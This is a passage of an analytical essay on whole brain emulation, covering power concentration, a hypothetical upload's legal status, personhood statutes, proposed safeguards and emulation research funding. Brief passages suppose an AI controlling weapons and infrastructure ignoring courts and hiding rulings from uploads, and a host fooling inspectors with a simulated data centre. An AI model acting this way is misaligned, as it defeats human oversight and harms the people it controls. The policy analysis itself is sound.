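All this assumes that nobody has an overwhelming advantage when uploads arrive. If human-level AI comes first, as seems likely, someone may already have one. The million chips that run 50 uploads could run roughly 60,000 to 125,000 copies of a large AI model, so a government with loyal AI would have little to fear from a small group of uploads.

A contributor to a forum thread, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argues that this order of events might make Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions worse, because a highly competent AI could probably hack or enslave an upload easily. The contributor adds that AIs might decide emulation was unnecessary, in which case there might be no human uploads at all.

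Others might also have divided up the resources before uploads arrive. MacAskill thinks settlement of other star systems could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to improve itself rapidly. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever receives them first could keep them forever. Uploads who arrived later would own only what others chose to give them, however fast they could think.

Early uploads could still matter in two cases. A ruler who already had loyal AI might upload himself to avoid dying, and his power as an upload would come from what he had owned before the scan. Governments might also halt advanced AI but allow emulation to continue. The halt would have to last until emulation worked, and the uploads would then need more time to build up their numbers. If emulation took another twelve months and the halt had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would last the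 full year about 35 per cent of the time.

### What founding groups can and cannot tell us

MacAskill uses the founders of the United States to show how a small group might influence the distant future. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in modified form for about 250 years. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the distant future without any technology for controlling it.

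The example makes it plausible that people who write the rules at an unsettled moment can have influence out of proportion to their numbers, but it doesn't show how often this happens. People remember the founders whose work lasted, but France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, and most of the people who wrote them are now obscure. The American founders didn't get everything they wanted either. Later generations fought a civil war and abolished the slavery that the original constitution had protected. Much of that constitution may have lasted because people who disagreed with the founders could amend it, whereas a group of uploads trying to preserve its own values would want to prevent such amendments.

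MacAskill's other examples concern the suppression of opponents. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such cases show that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs and can sometimes destroy an alternative for good, but they are weaker evidence that rulers can preserve their own beliefs. In the sixteenth century, for example, Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everybody to attend Catholic Mass. She died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth I soon outlawed the Mass.

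If Mary I of England had been uploaded, she would not have had to leave the throne to Elizabeth. History supports this part of the argument, because rulers' deaths have often undone their plans. But no ruler has lived for centuries, so we can't learn from history whether such a ruler would keep power or lose it to a rebellion, a rival or another copy of herself.

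## Law and proposed safeguards for uploads

No country has passed a law about human uploads, and no court has had to decide their legal status. If a company started Nora's upload tomorrow, judges would have to reason from existing laws about death, data, property and AI. Under nearly all of these laws, she would have fewer rights than the company that ran her.

### What a court would make of Nora's upload

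Most American states follow the Uniform Determination of Death Act (1981) or something close to it. Under the Act, a person is dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Someone whose brain technicians have fixed and sliced meets both tests. Nora's marriage would end and her heirs would inherit her house before anyone ran the scan. Her upload could argue that the loss of brain function was reversible, because a computer now does what her brain did, but the permanent loss of circulation and breathing would still be enough under the Act.

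Nora's upload would also have trouble proving that she is a human being. Under 1 U.S.C. § 8, the word "person" in federal statutes includes every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* born alive. The section doesn't exclude anybody else, and Nora was born, so the case would depend on whether the upload is Nora. A judge who believed that personal identity depends on the body would see a new entity with no birth and no nationality.

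European data law would not help much either. The General Data Protection Regulation (2016) protects data about living people, and its recital 27 lets member states make their own rules for data about the dead. France lets people leave instructions about their data. Denmark extends the protection for ten years after death, so a scan stored for thirty years after death would be without it for the last twenty.

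In England and Wales, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows a digital thing to be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim, but courts must decide which ones qualify. A file that anybody can copy without depriving its holder is a weak candidate. The company wouldn't need to own the file, though, because it would own the drives and chips, and Nora's consent form would probably let it use whatever was on them. If it made her work for nothing, she could not sue, because courts hear claims only from legal persons.

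### Statutes against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho's House Bill 720 (2022) denies it to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota's House Bill 1361 (2023) excludes much the same list from the state's general definition of a person. Utah's House Bill 249 (2024) bars government entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI and, among other things, land, weather, plants and any other nonhuman member of a taxonomic domain.

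The legislators seem to have been thinking of lakes and chatbots rather than copied people. Nora's lawyer could argue that Nora is not an artificial intelligence, because her mind developed in a human head and technicians only copied it, whereas engineers design artificial intelligence. The other side would answer that the program is artificial whatever its source, and that even if it were not, a rack of chips is an inanimate object.

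Laws that define AI by what it does would hurt uploads most. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, covers software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which describes an upload almost exactly. It would also bar AI systems from marrying or owning property. The EU's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs. An upload who sorted job applications for a living might therefore count as a high-risk system, in which case the upload's host would have to arrange human oversight.

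None of these laws would defeat Nora's claim if a court had already decided that her upload was the human being Nora. But they would make it easier for an unsure judge to reject the claim, and in Utah no agency could make an exception for her.

### Brain data and preserved brains

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a company that sells headsets for recording brain waves, to delete the data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. That remedy suits a headset user, but deleting an upload's data could be the worst thing a host did to it, because the data would include the upload's own mind.

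California's Senate Bill 1223 (2024) protects neural data, defined as information obtained by measuring nervous system activity. An electron microscope scan of a brain measures the structure of dead tissue, so it may fall outside the definition. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, urging governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It mainly concerns devices that read or alter the nervous systems of living people.

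Preserved brains come under older laws, most of them written for funerals and organ donation. In the United States, people usually leave their bodies to a cryonics organisation as an anatomical gift. In 2010 the Iowa Court of Appeals sided with Alcor, which wanted to exhume Orville Richardson because he had paid it to preserve his head. British Columbia forbids selling preservation on the expectation that the remains will be resuscitated, although a scanning company could argue that uploading doesn't resuscitate the remains. In 2006 France's Conseil d'État upheld a refusal to let a man keep his parents' bodies in a freezer. In 2016 an English judge ruling on a dying 14-year-old's wish for cryonic preservation suggested that the practice might need proper regulation.

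The Human Tissue Act 2004, which applies in England, covers material that contains human cells. It would stop applying once technicians had turned the cells into images, and the person might begin to need protection at that point.

### Exit, running time and consent

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a principle that would avoid some of these puzzles. If two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, neither what they run on nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status. A legislature that adopted this principle would not need to decide whether the upload was Nora, but it would still have to decide whether she had experiences. For that, it could use the principle of analogy, which Sandberg proposed for emulated animals, and assume by default that she could feel whatever the original could.

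*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they had tried to adapt a declaration of human rights to a world it doesn't fit. This criticism is reasonable for minds unlike ours, but less so for uploads, who are human minds. Uploads need extra rights because ordinary human rights assume a body that nobody can copy, pause or send over a network.

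To end confinement, the law could give uploads a right to exit, which would require a host to transfer an upload's complete state to another host of her choice. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation is a modest precedent, since it lets people take data they have provided from one company to another. A court could order the transfer, and a public host could accept people whom no company wanted. The right would fail if the old host kept a secret backup or the upload couldn't afford a new machine, as described earlier. It would also fail if one company owned the only suitable data centre.

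Some uploads might prefer a right to a physical body. It would matter a great deal to an upload who wanted to hug her children, but it would not free her from her host unless the body could carry the hardware that runs her mind. Twenty thousand chips don't fit into a robot's head, so her mind would stay in the data centre and control the robot by radio. The host could cut the link or alter what the robot's cameras showed her.

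Guaranteed running time would protect an upload whose host wanted to switch her off. Nora could put money into a trust before the scan, but the beneficiary normally enforces a trust, and an upload who isn't a legal person couldn't do so. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, allows a trust for a purpose, with a named person to enforce it. The standard limit for such a trust is 21 years. An upload running at five times living speed would experience 105 years in that time, or none if she spent it in storage.

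Copying would dilute a public guarantee, and biological people could lose out too. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if rapidly multiplying digital minds had an equal claim to a basic income, they could quickly exhaust it. Suppose a country of 10 million people pays each of them $20,000 a year, for a total of $200 billion. If uploads copied themselves until the population reached a billion, the same budget would pay each person $200 a year. At Hanson's $2 an hour, $200 would run an upload for 100 hours, and a biological person couldn't live on it.

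Guaranteeing an upload's storage would be much cheaper than guaranteeing that it keeps running. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI developers keep the final states of their most advanced systems, and spend perhaps 0.1 per cent of the running budget on doing so. For an upload run on present chips, that share would be about $350,000 a year. This would protect the upload from deletion, but it could still be left in storage indefinitely.

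Requiring consent for each copy would stop a host from treating one signature as permission to create a workforce. The host would have to tell Nora what job each copy would do and for how long, then ask the new copy again once she was awake. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not reliable protection, even for minds as capable as human adults. A host can engineer consent, and copying one unusually compliant person can create an enormous exploited underclass whose members have all consented. The rule would therefore need minimum conditions that no copy could waive, like those in employment law.

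Bostrom and Shulman also propose a check on editing. A version of the upload saved before the edit would wake, see the edit's effects, and approve or veto it. She might well object if the host had removed her wish to leave. But a host that held the saved version could restart her until she approved, so an outside registrar would have to keep it and ask only once. The law would also have to provide for the earlier Nora after she answers, because she would be awake and might not want to stop.

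### Secret copies, inspectors and shared hardware

These rights cannot help an upload whom nobody outside knows about. Bostrom and Shulman observe that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold such minds, including privately owned computers. A ban on running uploads secretly would be fairly easy to enforce on present chips, because one upload would draw about 14 megawatts and the power company would notice. If an upload needed only 20 watts, as a living brain does, she would use less power than many laptops, so inspectors would have to look inside the machine to find her.

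Such inspections would threaten the privacy of everybody else on the computer. Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind, with source code that all parties can read beforehand. It would have full access to the computer, report whether criminal activity was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. If the inspector were a person, it would have to agree to this.

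If an inspector ran on the host's own hardware, the host might fool it with a simulated data centre. The inspector would therefore need a separate machine connected directly to the real data centre, and encryption might still hide some things from it. Mistakes would also be hard to correct. Suppose inspectors checked a million computers, ten of which held abused uploads, and flagged all ten but also flagged one in every thousand of the others. About 99 per cent of the roughly 1,010 alarms would be false, and no inspector could explain what it had seen. A second inspector with different code could check each alarm, provided it arrived before the host moved the victims.

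Dividing control over the hardware could prevent some abuse between inspections. Five institutions, such as a court, a university, a union of uploads and two companies, could each hold part of a cryptographic key. Starting, copying or editing an upload would require any three parts. If each institution independently had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.9 per cent.

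In practice, one government might pressure all five. The chips would probably have to hold the upload's data in readable form while she ran, so an engineer with access to them might not need the key. A thief who broke in remotely could also bypass the institutions, which is one more reason for Eckersley and Sandberg's emphasis on secure computers.

Someone would also have to write the software that controlled the keys. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. They suggest that the less skilled party design the bot and the more skilled party inspect it, because a less skilled inspector could miss a hidden flaw. By that reasoning, the uploads' advocates should write the control software, if they can, and the hosts should check it.

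### Limits on copying and the million extra voters

A cap on copying uploads could protect wages, welfare budgets and elections. Shulman and Bostrom defend the idea by imagining that biological people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce this way, so a similar limit for uploads need not be discriminatory.

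One proposal is to set a quota of permits or require a bond large enough to meet the new person's needs. For one copy running at $2 an hour, the bond would be $584,000, as calculated earlier. On present chips it would be about $12 billion, which only states and very large companies could pay.

A cap is hard to enforce because an illegal copy is still a person, so the state can't undo the offence by deleting her and would have to punish whoever made her. Members of a superorganism might not fear personal punishment, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions target the group's goals or the creators of its members.

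They argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Suppose 5.1 million voters support the Blues and 4.9 million support the Greens. The day before the election, a Green supporter makes a million copies of himself. If every copy can vote, the Greens win by 5.9 million to 5.1 million. The Blues could respond only by making copies too, and the side that could rent more chips would win.

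Tomas could not do this with present technology. Even if his copies voted in ten-minute turns, as in the earlier example, he would need to run nearly 14,000 at once. That would take almost three times the projected world stock of AI chips at the end of 2027. If each upload needed only 20 chips, one large AI company could supply enough chips.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might have to share their voting power with the copies they create. If Tomas made a million copies, they would all share his one vote, so he would gain no voting power. Each new copy's share should come from whoever makes it. If it came from the whole group, one reckless copy could dilute everyone else's vote by making thousands more. If Tomas made one copy, each would have half a vote. If that copy then made another, those two would have a quarter each and Tomas would keep his half.

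Sharing one vote would become less fair as the copies diverged. After twenty years, the million copies might have different jobs, families and politics but still only one vote among them. The law could give each copy a full vote after 18 years, but it would have to count only calendar years during which the copy was running. If it counted subjective years, an upload running at 1,000 times living speed would qualify in under a week. If it counted years in storage, Tomas could store his copies until they qualified. Running them all for 18 years at $2 an hour each would cost about $315 billion, which is too much to spend on most elections but might not be too much for lasting control of a rich country.

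Either rule would require a register that traced every copy to an original. Uploads would also need a way to vote that did not pass through their host's software, because the host could otherwise alter their ballots.

### When the host is stronger than the state

All these safeguards need somebody who can force a host to comply. If a company ignores a court order to release Nora, the police can enter its data centre and take the drives. The company usually obeys because it expects the police to succeed. It might try to move her abroad first, since sending her 2.7 petabytes over a 100-gigabit link would take two and a half days. States would need treaties to get such people back.

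If the host is the state, its courts can restrain it only as long as officials and soldiers obey them. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise any automated police or army, so that nobody can use it for a coup. This supervision has to be in place before anyone attempts one. An AI that already controlled the weapons, factories and power stations would lose nothing by ignoring a judge, and could keep the uploads on its servers from hearing about the ruling. How it treated them would then depend on its goals, and a legal right would help them only if the AI happened to care about such rights.

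Uploads might also need laws that outlast any existing state. Suppose an upload society ran at 1,000 times biological speed and had a revolution or conquest once a century in its own time. One would then occur about every five weeks in outside time, and a biological person would live through about 800 of them in 80 years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require extremely stable peace and protection from expropriation. It may be hard to provide that much stability without also entrenching whoever provides it.

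### Whether to speed up emulation research

If law can't restrain a sufficiently powerful AI, the order in which emulation and AI arrive may matter more than any statute. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that emulation would probably improve humanity's chances of developing AI safely. Uploads would start with human values, and they could have more time for safety research. If one side in an arms race were four years ahead and ran its uploads at 1,000 times the speed of a living brain, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to prepare. At the fivefold speed of present chips, they would have 20, which would still be useful.

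Part of this plan relies on treating uploads in ways that the safeguards above would restrict. Salamon imagines repeatedly testing the same person from a saved state and placing copies in tightly controlled roles, although she accepts that moral objections might prevent this. She is least certain that anyone could make emulation come first, because progress in hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI.

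80,000 Hours warns that even if emulation did come first, humanity might have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. As an invented example, suppose that AI would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if it came first, and that uploads would carry a 10 per cent risk of their own but halve the risk from AI. The total risk with uploads first would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, barely lower than with AI alone. If uploads reduced the AI risk only to 15 per cent, the total would rise to 23.5 per cent. Uploads would therefore have to make AI considerably safer just to offset their own dangers.

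*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) argues that emulation is unlikely to arrive in time to help, since human-level AI will probably come first and do the same work far more cheaply. On this view, the best case for funding emulation now is that governments might halt advanced AI long enough for emulation to be finished.

The memo estimates the benefit of spending $100 million. The money would bring uploads forward by Δ = 0.3 months, when they would otherwise take T = 12 months from the start of the halt. If the halt has a constant risk h of collapsing each month, the chance that it collapses during the time saved is about:

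hΔe^(−hT)

This peaks at 0.9 per cent when h = 1/T. The memo uses 0.3 per cent as a more reasonable figure. It multiplies this by a 1 per cent chance that such a halt happens and uploads are useful, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if uploads arrive before the halt collapses. The result is 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1, or three in a million.

Most of these inputs are guesses. Someone who thought a useful halt was ten times as likely would get three in 100,000, which some funders might consider good value. The memo also leaves out the moral status of uploads and their possible role in the longer-term future, so it doesn't address people who want emulation to save lives.

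The post *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly every problem in emulation would be very good for humanity, but that solving anything between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. Most projects that made progress would end in that range. A team that used machine learning to fill in whatever it couldn't measure in the brain would probably get a capable system before a human one, and lose the human values that made emulation attractive.

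One commenter on the post mostly agrees, but defends mapping the brain's wiring. They think smaller studies have already revealed much of what a wiring map, or connectome, could show about how the cortex learns. But they believe human drives such as compassion depend on a few thousand irregular groups of neurons, and laboratories carefully describe only about ten of these a year. A connectome could show which groups to study first, and so help researchers build AI with similar concern for others. The post's author replies that wiring alone wouldn't produce an upload, and is unsure whether a wiring map would help AI developers.

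*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene also concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because emulation may not require understanding the brain's algorithms. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The earlier worry that the update rules could help AI developers remains despite both points.

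For now, the case for studying how to govern emulation is stronger than the case for speeding it up, and 80,000 Hours agrees. Bostrom and Shulman thought in 2023 that it was too early to call for government regulation of digital minds. But Idaho and North Dakota had passed their laws on AI personhood by the end of that year, and a court could apply them to an upload even though legislators didn't have uploads in mind.
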